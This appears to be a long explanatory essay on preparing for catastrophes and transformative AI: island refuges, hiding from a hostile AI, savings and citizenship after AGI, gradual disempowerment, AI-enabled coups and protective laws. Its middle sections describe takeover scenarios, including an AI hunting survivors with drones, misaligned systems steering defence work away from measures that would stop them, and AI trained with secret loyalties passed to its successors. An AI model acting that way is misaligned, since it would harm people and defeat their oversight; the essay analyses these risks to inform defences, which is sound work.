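Isolation can protect a whole society from a pandemic. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa turned ships away, and nobody there died of influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, officials let in a ship with sick passengers, and the disease killed about a fifth of the population. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) scored island countries on population, location, resources and the ability to keep functioning alone. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

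New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have since studied whether such places could also survive without trade or normal sunlight. Their paper *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025) examines Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 90,000 people, as typical of the world's middle-sized cities. They used satellite images to measure lawns, parks and other open ground, then calculated which crops would feed the most people from the least land. In a normal climate, gardens within the city could feed about 20 percent of its residents. About 1,140 hectares just outside it could feed the rest, and another 110 hectares of rapeseed could supply biodiesel for the tractors. In a nuclear winter, gardens would feed only about 16 percent, and the best crops outside the city would change from potatoes to wheat and carrots.

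Wilson, Prickett and Boyd (2023), in *Food security during nuclear winter*, calculated that the food New Zealand normally exports contains 3.9 times as much energy as its population needs. A severe nuclear winter might cut production by 61 percent, which would still leave enough of this food to feed about one and a half times the population.

Islands also need fuel and machinery, as well as food. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022), Boyd and Wilson found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu looked most resilient. But they warned that New Zealand could still break down quickly, because it imports its refined fuel and can't make many essential machine parts. Without diesel, for example, tankers couldn't carry milk from farms to distant cities.

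This weakens the case for moving to New Zealand alone. Survival there would depend on the country still functioning, with stores of fuel and spare parts that only a government or large companies would hold. A newcomer would also be one more person to feed, and the border might already be shut. For people who already live there, however, the same preparations would also help after an earthquake or a blockade.

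### Would hiding from a hostile AI work?

Unlike a virus, an AI that caused a disaster for its own ends might search for survivors. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, an AI releases a dozen germs that spread unnoticed through major cities and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few people left in bunkers and submarines. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that private bunkers, fortified islands and security guards would fail against an AI that saw humanity as an obstacle.

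*AI 2027* is fiction, but an AI that controlled the world's factories might have little difficulty finding people. A drone that flies at 100 km an hour and scans a strip half a kilometre wide covers 50 square kilometres an hour, so a million of them could scan all the land on Earth in about three hours of flying. They would miss people deep underground, but a bioshelter constantly blows out warm air, and solar panels are easy to see from above. The AI might also find bioshelters without searching the land, by checking who had bought filters for them.

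However, finding the last survivors usually takes much more effort than finding the first. *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats* (Cruz et al., 2009) describes how conservationists spent about $6.1 million removing more than 79,000 goats from Santiago Island in the Galápagos. About $2 million of that went on the last 1,000 goats, or $2,000 each, compared with about $50 each for the others. An AI that only aimed to get people out of its way might well stop before it found the last survivors.

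The conservationists kept going, however, because a few surviving goats could have bred and restored the population. They released goats with radio collars, which sought out the others and led hunters to them. People in hiding could be exposed in a similar way, because they would want to find relatives, trade and listen for news, and any radio message they sent could give them away. Whether an AI hunted down the last few survivors would depend mostly on whether it thought they could ever threaten it again.

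*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, an essay in favour of trying to survive, argues that people would be no danger to an AI once it had copied itself widely and blocked the development of any rival. It advises being harmless, avoiding work on AI, and living somewhere without valuable metals, perhaps on a boat. A commenter replied that people kill plenty of harmless ants, and that survivors would have to be useful, or at least take more resources to kill than they used up.

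The stronger an AI is, the less reason it has to fear survivors, but the more easily it can kill them. A weak AI would have fewer drones to send after them, while a very strong one could kill a family in the forest with almost no effort, perhaps without noticing them. If its industry boiled the oceans, for example, living on a boat would be more dangerous than living in most other places.

Hiding therefore can't protect people for long from an AI that keeps expanding and cares nothing about them. An AI that cares slightly could keep people alive whether or not they had hidden. So hiding could help mainly during the takeover itself. Greenblatt's Redwood Research estimate is that the takeover kills about 25 percent of people on average in the 85 percent of cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. About 5 of those 25 points come from cases where everyone dies, so perfect hiding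 places could prevent at most about 17 percentage points (0.85 × 20) of his overall 50 percent death toll. Real hiding places would prevent far less, since people would need to know when to go in, and most couldn't leave their homes and jobs on a guess.

Defences such as masks and clean air might help more by discouraging an attack than by protecting people during one. Vitalik Buterin argues that even a good chance of an attack partly failing could deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. He adds three conditions: many independent authorities must control local security, the AI must not be able to hack all of them at once, and it must not persuade people that they need no defences.

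Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, doubts that the world would meet those conditions. In Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he objects that AI systems would be designing the defences by then. If all the best systems were misaligned, they could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence, asking human experts for theirs, and treating any good idea the AI left out as a warning. Kokotajlo thought people would seldom agree on what such an omission meant. Yudkowsky added that societies rarely build defences early, and that even Covid didn't end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

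This objection applies strongly to defences that don't exist yet, such as an automatic system for tuning people's immune systems, but much less to stockpiled rubber respirators, which people can make and test today without help from an AI they distrust. Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single strike.

An AI that attacked early might lose a messy war because it ran out of spare parts or people cut its power. Survivors would then face an ordinary pandemic or famine without an AI hunting them, and masks, stored food or a well-prepared island would be useful again.

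## Do savings, property or citizenship protect people who have lost power to AI?

People who survive the arrival of powerful AI with enough to eat could still find that nobody needs their work or political support. Savings, property and the right citizenship might then support a comfortable life, but only if whoever holds power still honours those claims.

### Why wages could fall while owners grow rich

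Most people have influence mainly because others need their work. Employers pay for it, and a government that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to consider what they want. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L argues that people would lose this leverage with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any mental work a person can. *Capital* means assets such as factories, data centres and software, and the money to buy them. Today an investor who wants a breakthrough has to find and persuade rare, talented people. With AGI, the investor could pay for more copies of the best AI instead. Money would then buy more than ever, and people with only their labour to sell would have little to bargain with.

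In the past, more capital has usually meant higher wages. Trammell and Patel explain this with hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and hands become more valuable. If robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding capital without running short of workers, and nearly all income could eventually go to the owners.

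Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns this into a model. In its simplest version, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Workers' share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the world's computing power and *H* is the computing power it would take to do everyone's work by machine. *Q* keeps growing and *H* doesn't, so the share falls towards zero.

This could take more than a decade. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. For 8 billion people's share to fall to 1 percent, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 8 million to 800 million. If it tripled every year, that would take roughly 14 to 19 years. It would happen sooner if AI could do a job with fewer operations than a brain uses.

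Wages can rise even as workers' share of the economy shrinks, if the economy grows enough. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce things. If total wages were lower, a group of workers could cut themselves off from AI, produce what they used to, and be better off.

But the argument fails if that group also needs land or energy that the AI economy wants. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) discusses robots that might cost about $0.20 an hour. No employer would pay a person much more than that for the same work. Someone could live on that wage if robots had made everything else equally cheap, but robots can't make more land, and solar farm operators might outbid people for the fields that grow their food. Restrepo points out that wages and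 land rents combined would still rise, but that wouldn't help a tenant.

The total also doesn't show how individual workers fare. Restrepo expects that if AI learns new tasks in sudden jumps, some workers will temporarily earn much more while others will lose much of their pay very quickly.

Other recent models use different assumptions about what machines can do. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for workers and rise if production still requires both, but income shifts towards owners of capital in either case. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), workers keep a fixed share of income if machines can never do some essential physical task. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between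 1954 and 2019. For most of that period new machines needed people to run them, so the estimate is better evidence about the next few years of automation than about a world where AI can do every job.

### The case for saving

In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) recommends building substantial savings in case wages collapse. Long-term fixed-rate debt and investments that gain from an AI boom could also help.

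Even a small investment might be enough protection. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calculates in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grew 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market now would become $2.5 million. That assumes the shares keep pace with the economy. If they doubled in value only half as often as the economy doubled in size, the $25,000 would become $250,000.

Trammell and Patel argue that ordinary investors might fall behind because many fast-growing AI companies are private and open only to large investors. Most people also own few shares of any kind. The richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half hold 1 percent.

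Property, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house a bad way to profit from automation because it doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. It also comes with little land, whereas the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But people who have paid off their mortgage don't have to pay rent, so a house could protect someone without a wage even if it were a poor investment.

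Borrowing at a fixed rate to profit from an AI boom is risky. Someone who had borrowed at 4.5 percent for 30 years could earn far more than that by investing during the boom. But a £200,000 mortgage on those terms costs about £1,010 a month, and a borrower who lost their job would still owe it. If AI made most things cheaper, prices and wages could fall while the debt stayed the same. Most British borrowers can't fix a rate for 30 years anyway, because their fixed rates usually last only two to five years.

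Savings may be most useful during the transition. Alexander warns that workers in the first industries AI takes over could have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them. A household that spends £2,500 a month would need £30,000 to get through a year without wages. This reason for saving doesn't depend on 100-fold growth or on choosing the right shares, and the money would be just as useful after an ordinary redundancy.

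### The case for spending now

John-Clark Levin gives nearly the opposite advice in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026). He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050. He expects AGI within a decade and thinks it will probably go either very well or very badly. If it goes well, people will be so much richer that today's savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. So he says a family that has been putting off a trip to Italy should go now.

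A reader objected that $1,000 invested now might become $1 million by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. Levin replied that most people have no investment with that high an expected return. He also expects time, rather than money, to limit what people can enjoy, and he expects governments to restrict what the very rich can buy. He then narrowed his claim to people in their twenties and thirties who are saving to retire in a world much like that of 2026. He still supports keeping an emergency fund.

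Some people in the technology industry told Rob Price of Business Insider that they have stopped saving for retirement, in a report republished in Chinese by Huxiu (2026). Kokotajlo stopped in 2020, when he was 28, and plans to have less money each year. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has also stopped, because he expects the world to change so much that he finds it hard to imagine leaving the money untouched until he is 60.

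Others responded to the same prospect by trying to earn or save more. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, believes he has only a few years left to build wealth for himself and his children, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*. The philosopher David Thorstad, who distrusts grand predictions about AI, told Price that he had increased his savings because of the uncertainty.

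People who are optimistic about AI can also decide against saving. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk calls saving pointless because he expects AI and robots to end scarcity. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is optimistic about AI too but argues that it can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, disagree about whether to pay into a pension. One had opted out of a workplace scheme and another regretted every payment, but several still pay into theirs. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone who compares their changed expectations to a terminal diagnosis still saves for retirement but spends more freely on quality of life.

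One contributor to the forum suggests estimating the chance that AI will *not* have transformed the economy by retirement, then saving that fraction of the usual amount. Someone who put that chance at 40 percent and would normally save £300 a month would save £120. This assumes savings would be worthless in a transformed economy, although the contributor also suggests that people save more if AI seems likely to take their jobs soon.

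British employees who opt out of a workplace pension usually lose their employer's contribution, which must be at least 3 percent of qualifying earnings. But they normally can't withdraw pension money before they are 55, or 57 from 2028, so a 35-year-old who loses their job to AI needs savings outside the pension.

### What a saved pound buys in four futures

Levin's choice between abundance and death leaves out the futures in which people live but have lost power.

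| Future | What happens | What a pound saved today buys |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | People still work and retire | About £3.20 of goods after 30 years, if it grows 4 percent a year faster than prices |
| Abundance shared | AI does most work and everyone receives a generous income | Very little that people wouldn't have anyway |
| Abundance held by owners | Most people can't live on their wages, but owners keep their income | Food, housing and medicine that the saver might otherwise go without |
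| Property rights gone | Whoever holds power ignores existing claims | Nothing |

The third future is the only one in which saving is clearly better than spending, and Alexander considers it unlikely. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls it "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and plenty.

But a small chance that owners keep the abundance can justify some saving. As an invented example, suppose a saved pound is worth as much as a pound spent today if little changes, 20 times as much if owners keep the abundance, and nothing in the other two futures. With a 50 percent chance of little change, saving is better than spending if the chance that owners keep the abundance is above 2.5 percent, since 0.5 + (0.025 × 20) = 1. If the saved pound is worth only five times as much in that future, the chance has to be above 10 percent.

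Each extra pound of savings is worth less than the last, because the first few thousand pay for food and the later ones for luxuries. Alexander thinks going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before AI transforms the economy would bring little more than pride. So the case for building a cushion of savings is good, but the case for giving up years of family life to become as rich as possible is much weaker.

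The calculation depends heavily on whether property rights hold. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI replaces most work and nobody shares the proceeds. With the 20-fold value, saving is better only if those in power would then be at least 25 percent likely to honour ordinary people's property.

### Would the powerful go on honouring property?

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes humans will keep their property. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares this assumption to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

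Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that even obedient AI would not make owners safe. States have usually had a practical reason to respect property, because people won't build companies if they expect the government to seize them. But AI would keep the factories running whoever owned them. In a war for survival, a government could take all the shares and lose nothing, and the former owners would have no army to stop it.

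This argument is stronger for billionaires than for people with small pensions. A government short of weapons might seize an AI company, but small savers would own so little of a much larger economy that taking their money would hardly be worth the trouble. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about killing them. But leaving small savers alone still requires some restraint, and Levin doubts that it would last. He argues that a modest shareholding would bring lasting influence only if power were concentrated enough to shut out billions of people, but not so concentrated that the richest owners could dispossess everyone else.

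People could also lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it because they would be better investors. Some people want to let AI systems own property to give them a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz replies that AI systems could respect one another's property and still take ours.

Some groups have lost political power and stayed rich. In the 1870s Japan's new government took away the feudal lords' domains and the samurai's hereditary pay, and eventually gave them bonds in exchange. Most lords remained wealthy, but many ordinary samurai received too little to live on, and inflation soon made their bonds worth even less. White South Africans lost their monopoly on political power in 1994, but a 2017 government audit found that they still held 72 percent of individually owned farmland.

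Other groups lost both. Native American nations had treaties with the United States that guaranteed their land. Between 1887 and 1934, their holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million, largely because Congress divided shared land into private plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. Many families then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* makes the related point that people can permanently lose future shares in AI wealth only if the rules allow them to sell. Nazi Germany stripped Jews of full citizenship in 1935, made them register their property in 1938, and in 1941 began automatically confiscating the remaining property of those it deported abroad.

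These are a few cases rather than a systematic sample, but they differ in how much those in power needed the people who had lost it. South Africa's new government needed white citizens' taxes, skills and investment, and was bound by a constitution that both sides had negotiated. American settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. A government or an AI that no longer needed human work would be closer to the settlers' position. That is a reason to trust property less than its record in stable democracies suggests.

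### What citizenship could add

Citizenship might protect more people than savings, because so many people have no savings. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. If AI made a country enormously rich, its government could support every citizen with a small share of the proceeds. Todd therefore suggests becoming a citizen of a country likely to control AI wealth, such as the United States or a close ally.

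Trammell and Patel's model supports this advice. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and employing cheap labour to run them. If labour no longer matters, they can't catch up this way, and their people would depend on the generosity of foreigners. L Rudolf L thinks governments would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens.

Alaska already pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. But the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature can decide each year how much to pay. Alaskans can vote out legislators who cut the dividend too far, but people who had lost their political power couldn't.

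A government can also take citizenship away or ignore it. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the nationality of tens of thousands of people, including many women who had gained it by marriage. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes. Roughly two-thirds were American citizens, and many lost farms and businesses.

A second citizenship can help when only one government turns hostile, but it wouldn't help against an AI that controlled every country. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asian population 90 days to leave and seized what they left behind. About 28,000 of them, mostly British passport holders, resettled in Britain, but their passports didn't save their houses or shops.

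Changing citizenship is also slow. Most permanent residents of the United States must wait five years before they can apply, and becoming a permanent resident can take years longer. If the forecasts of transformative AI by 2027 or 2028 are right, it is probably too late to start. Claiming a passport through a parent or grandparent is a much easier precaution for those who qualify. Moving to another country for this reason alone would be a large bet on which governments will hold AI power and whether they'll share it with newcomers.

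### Health, relationships and skills

Levin also recommends preparations that don't depend on anyone honouring a contract. He advises people to avoid motorcycles, hard drugs and drunk driving, partly because he expects AI to produce treatments that greatly extend healthy life. Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58 percent of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44. There is very strong evidence that avoiding drunk driving saves lives, but no one knows whether the treatments will arrive or whether people without power would get them.

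Losing a job can damage health. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Lower earnings probably explain part of this, so the finding might not apply to people with a generous basic income.

The evidence on relationships is also strong, though it establishes cause less firmly. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies with more than 300,000 participants and found that people with stronger relationships had 50 percent higher odds of surviving over an average of seven and a half years. Most of the studies were observational, so part of the link may arise because illness causes people to lose touch with friends.

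People may need to build these ties before they lose their work. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologists Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that the unemployed villagers did less, even though their free time was unlimited. Library loans fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for them. Many families were desperately poor, so the study can't show how people would spend their time if AI had made them rich.

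Local ties also help in disasters. *The Physical and Social Determinants of Mortality in the 3.11 Tsunami* (Aldrich and Sawada, 2015) compared Japanese towns and villages after the 2011 tsunami and found fewer deaths in places with stronger social ties, after accounting for the height of the wave. Because the study is about escaping a flood, it is only indirect evidence that such ties would help people through decades under a government that no longer needs its citizens.

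The case for learning particular skills is weaker. Levin expects jobs built on human relationships to resist automation longest. Restrepo doubts that a human touch would protect many of these jobs, and asks whether a parent would turn down far better treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it. He still thinks people might keep working in areas such as hospitality and live performance, though without rising wages.

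Practical skills can replace some lost income. In the late 1990s, after the Soviet economy collapsed, Russian households grew about 90% of the country's potatoes, mostly on small plots. But growing food takes land, so this skill would be much less useful to people who had lost their property.

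## What can societies do in advance about a loss of human power without mass death?

Savings and citizenship protect people only if those in power honor them. A society could instead try to keep power spread among many people. There are two main ways AI might take power from most people without killing them: institutions could gradually stop needing people, or a small group could use AI to seize control.

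### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's work, taxes and obedience, a need that is easy to overlook because every society has had it. L Rudolf L expects people to lose the leverage this need gives them with AGI.

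Coffee shops exist because customers have money to spend, and most customers earn it by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. If wages collapsed and nothing replaced them, businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Managers would also feel pressure to let AI make decisions, because a firm that waited for human approval could lose business to faster rivals.

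Governments depend on people too. More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, paid mostly out of wages, so the government has a reason to keep people healthy and educated. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and policed the streets with machines would have much less to fear from a strike or a protest. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to write and interpret laws.

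The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and increasingly swapped ideas with one another, a harmful belief could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it.

If people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that let them replace more. People could end up with little influence this way even if nobody planned it and each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

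Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing oil wealth generally didn't make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when drillers struck oil there in 1969, and has remained one, so it may matter whether strong institutions come before the money. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, though, so they can't show what a government would do if it needed neither.

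### How a small group could seize power

A coup could take power from people much faster. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three ways it might happen. Plotters could use AI to take over a country's armed forces. A private group could build its own army of AI-controlled drones and robots. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on their power.

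All three are difficult today because they need many people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and he backed down within about six hours. When the constitutional court later removed Yoon from office, it attributed the failure of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Obedient military robots would have carried out the same orders fully, which would have removed one of the obstacles Yoon faced.

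*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also warns about secret loyalties. An executive or a hacker could train an AI system to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army might buy thousands of copies without knowing whom the copies would obey.

Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires someone to intend it and leaves a few people in power. But a gradual loss of influence would make a coup easier, because when a government needs fewer people, fewer could stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

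### Why the protections have to come first

Stored food and shelters would do nothing about either of these dangers, because people would lack a way to make anyone listen to them. A law limiting the use of police robots might help, but people need power to pass and enforce it, so they have to act before they lose that power. The same law makes a loss of power less likely and limits how far it can go, so preparation and prevention largely overlap here.

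People can lose bargaining power before they lose the vote or any legal right. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios couldn't make films without them. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the same strike would achieve very little.

Some measures are still closer to preparation than prevention, because they would help people recover from a partial loss of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A government could preserve some of these ways by keeping paper ballots, training enough officials to run a tax office without AI, and signing contracts that let it switch to another AI supplier. These steps are cheap, but they would do little against an AI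 that could use force.

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Their suggestions, like those of researchers who study coups, are partial measures.

### Measuring human influence

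If people could lose influence without noticing, governments need a way to measure that loss. The best-known candidate is labour's share of income, the percentage of what businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the United States, this share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and was still 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). It fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Productivity and Costs*).

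Gradual disempowerment would reduce workers' share of national income, but AI probably isn't the main cause of the decline so far. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of America's central bank, said in a speech that the decline began in 2001, long before modern chatbots. The economist Gregory Daco thinks the surprising recent gains in productivity also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026). In July, Barr found little evidence that AI was displacing workers across the economy, though it may have made some jobs harder for young people to enter (*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, 2026).

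The speed of the fall is more informative than the record. Since early 2000 the share has dropped by about 0.4 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 125 years. Between the first and third quarters of 2026 it dropped one point, nearly five times as fast, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend. In the latest quarter Americans worked as many hours as before and their hourly pay rose faster than prices, but their share fell because output per hour rose faster still.

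Labour's share also measures income rather than influence. Workers could receive a smaller share and still vote a government out, while well-paid workers under a dictator could have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. The share of tax revenue that comes from wages would also be useful, since it is closer to what makes a government depend on its citizens.

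*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a loss of influence in individual lives. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that the AI could distort users' view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a severe risk, but the risk became more common over time. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, which suggests that people may not object as they lose influence.

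Governments would have to begin measuring soon, because without a baseline nobody can tell how much has changed. Even good figures might not help, because nobody knows how low any of them could go before people lost the ability to recover. The loss could be especially hard to see in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go undetected until people had already ceded their authority. Legislators could also watch a figure fall for years and do nothing. They could avoid this by tying an action to the figure in advance, such as a payment to every citizen that rises automatically when labour's share of income falls below a set level.

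### Keeping humans in key decisions

Laws can reserve certain decisions for people. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Governments could extend such rules to criminal sentencing, the use of force, the running of elections and changes to AI regulation. They would need to do this before agencies dismissed the staff who know how to make these decisions, because people who have never decided a case unaided would be poor at checking a machine's decisions.

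The most likely way for a rule that keeps humans in charge to fail is that people approve whatever the computer recommends. An official who must sign off 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. People can defer too much even when they aren't rushed. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting, after faulty software showed money missing from their branches. Human prosecutors, judges and juries handled these cases, but the law presumed that computers worked properly. Keeping humans in charge therefore does little good unless they have time, independent evidence and no reason to fear the consequences of saying no.

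Competition could also undermine the rule. If an AI makes better decisions than people do, human review loses some of that benefit, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the bigger the loss, the more incentive companies have to get round the law. Countries that insisted on human decisions could become poorer and weaker than those that didn't.

Some people think it would be a mistake to insist that humans keep making the decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI that really shared people's aims could increase their control over what happens. This is a strong objection to having a human approve every loan or bus timetable. It is much weaker for the few decisions that determine whether people can take the power back, because if AI made those, a mistake about its aims would be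 very hard to correct.

### Spreading income and ownership

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that if wages collapsed, governments could easily tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Such a tax could raise enough to replace wages. American workers now receive about 53 percent of what businesses produce, so replacing all of their pay would take about that share of today's output, on top of existing taxes on profits. If AI tripled output, about 18 percent of it would provide the same income.

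Kulveit and colleagues object that such a tax solves an economic problem by making people depend on the state. Governments that rely on their citizens' taxes have to keep those citizens productive and reasonably cooperative. But a government that paid for everyone's food and rent could threaten to stop the payments to anyone who protested.

Giving people shares in AI companies could reduce that danger, because owners receive income without asking the government for it. The poorer half of American households own almost no shares today, so a government would have to buy shares or require large AI companies to issue them, then put an equal number in an account for each citizen.

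People might not keep their shares for long. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years managers and a small number of very rich men controlled much of Russian industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop someone from selling shares to pay for an operation. Shares without votes would give people an income but no say in what the companies did.

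A national fund is harder for individuals to lose. Norway has invested its oil revenue in one since 1996, and by the end of 2025 it was worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. But the fund took nearly 30 years to grow that large, and the government controls it. If AI could replace most workers within a few years, a country starting now would have to take a large stake in AI companies almost at once, while voters could still overcome the owners' opposition. And any scheme limited to one country's citizens would leave out most of the world.

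### Limits on AI in police and armies

Limits on armed AI are meant to preserve the ability of many people to refuse to take part in a seizure of power, which saved South Korea's parliament. A country could require human officers to approve any use of force against its own citizens and keep enough of them that any leader would need their help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend building AI systems that refuse to assist a coup, having outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several developers so that no single company could control it all.

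These rules must be in force before machines could defeat the country's human soldiers and police, because after that, whoever commanded the machines could ignore the rules. That point could come with little warning, since a software update might be enough to let a drone that now needs a human's approval act on its own.

Foreign rivalry is the most obvious threat to these limits. If one country's drones fire in a tenth of a second and another's wait for an officer's approval, the second country will want to take the officer out of the decision. Governments could apply looser rules at the border than at home, but drones deployed at the border could also be turned on the country's own people. Leaders may also want armed AI for the same reason it is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems under firm control don't form independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction.

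If AI is trained to refuse unlawful orders, someone has to decide which orders are unlawful, and anyone who controls the training could change that decision. Requiring several institutions to approve each change would reduce this risk, as long as no one person controlled them all. The AI would also have to accept correction from its legitimate overseers, since it could also refuse orders for bad reasons.

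### Rights that are hard to repeal

Countries can protect a right by making it difficult to remove. An amendment to the American constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its protection of human dignity. A country could use similar rules to guarantee each citizen a share of AI income, a hearing before a human judge, and elections in which only humans vote.

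Such guarantees can take a long time to pass, but they don't always. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age to 18 by an amendment that the states approved within about 100 days. That speed depended on broad agreement, which would be harder to get for a measure that took money from the country's richest companies.

A guarantee works only if someone enforces it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and assembly, and the government shot hundreds of thousands of people over the following two years. Strict rules for amendment can also fail when one party becomes too strong. In Hungary's 2010 election, the Fidesz alliance won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats, which let it replace the constitution the next year without votes from other parties. Courts and police that no longer needed the public's cooperation would have even less reason to defend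 people's rights.

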